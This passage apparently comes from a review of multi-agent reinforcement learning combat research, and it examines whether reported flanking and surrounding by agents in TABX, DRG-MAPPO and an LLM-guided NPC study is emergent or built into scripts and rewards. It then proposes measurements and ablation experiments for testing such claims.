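Facing matters more directly in *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), a new simulator. A unit sees only a fan-shaped area ahead and hits only what stands in a rectangle in front of it, and turning takes up an action. Damage is the same from every side, but a unit attacked from behind can neither see nor hit its attacker until it turns. The designers scripted some enemies, the "Assassins", to try to get behind their targets, so flanking by those units is not emergent.

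Lee and colleagues also include a scenario named *encirclement*, in which agents lose reward while they are within reach of a stationary enemy and have not yet hit it. MAPPO with a moderate exploration bonus needed about 20 million steps to match a version with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states. They report win rates for this scenario, which don't show whether the winning teams surrounded an enemy. The simulator records every unit's position and orientation, so the share of hits from outside the target's field of view would be easy to calculate.

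The air-combat study *DRG-MAPPO* reports an emergent "bait-and-flank", in which one aircraft keeps flying forward and draws fire while the other goes around to the side. The evidence is a single battle against a rule-based opponent, the same battle the study uses as evidence of focus fire.

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026), five agents that shared one network fought a single stronger opponent. In one version, a language model, Mistral 7B, chose one of four modes for the squad every five seconds, and each mode had its own reward during training. The flanking mode rewarded an agent for standing between 60 and 120 degrees from the direction the opponent faced. The "Surround" mode gave a reward proportional to the sine of that angle. Because these modes rewarded the tactics directly, any flanking that followed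 was part of the design.

The "Surround" reward scores each agent separately and is highest when the agent is at a right angle to the opponent's line of sight, so it doesn't measure whether the agents form a ring. Five agents crowded together at the opponent's side would each earn the maximum, while five evenly spaced around it would average at most about 65% of that.

The language model chose "Surround" in 84% of its decisions. Against an opponent that switched tactics, the squad's win rate rose from 11% without the language model to 24% with it, over 100 battles each. Against an opponent that kept running away, the win rate rose from 90% to 93%, which could be chance. Against one that charged the nearest agent, it stayed at 8%, and the battles ended sooner. Nair and Karim suggest that the squad spread out when it should have concentrated its attack. That fits the disadvantage of splitting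 a force, but they didn't measure where the agents stood, and they trained only one model of each kind. They also propose a control, a squad fixed in "Surround" mode.

### Testing a claim of flanking

A credible claim starts with measurements of $R$ and the largest gap for every target with at least two attackers, taken over a few hundred battles and compared with the same measurements for a scripted team. If the learned team spreads out more than the scripted one, three experiments can show why.

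In a real division of labour, one Marine goes left because another went right. A researcher can test for this by flipping Marine A to the other side in what Marine B observes and checking whether B's preferred direction changes. If it doesn't, B may be following a memorised route. On SMAC's fixed starting positions, such a route would produce the same flank in every replay.

Researchers can test a claim of flanking by removing the manoeuvre's supposed advantage and retraining the team. A flank that works by bringing more units into range should disappear when the team retrains with a longer shooting range. In a simulator with fields of view, the equivalent test lets enemies see and hit in all directions. If the manoeuvre survives, it has some other benefit or none.

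To test whether a flanking detour matters, a script can move the flanking units along the direct path until their first shot, then return control to the network. A large drop in the win rate is evidence that the detour mattered. The win rate may drop somewhat even if it didn't, because the network has never trained from those positions.

Replays can still reveal a manoeuvre that nobody thought to count, and they are better evidence when raters don't know which kind of agent is playing. Ma and colleagues had seven people, from a professional player to a newcomer, each watch ten replays this way and asked them about general qualities such as resemblance to human play. Raters could also mark every flank they see in a random mixture of battles by learned and scripted teams, which would show whether the learned team's flanks stand out to someone who isn't expecting them.
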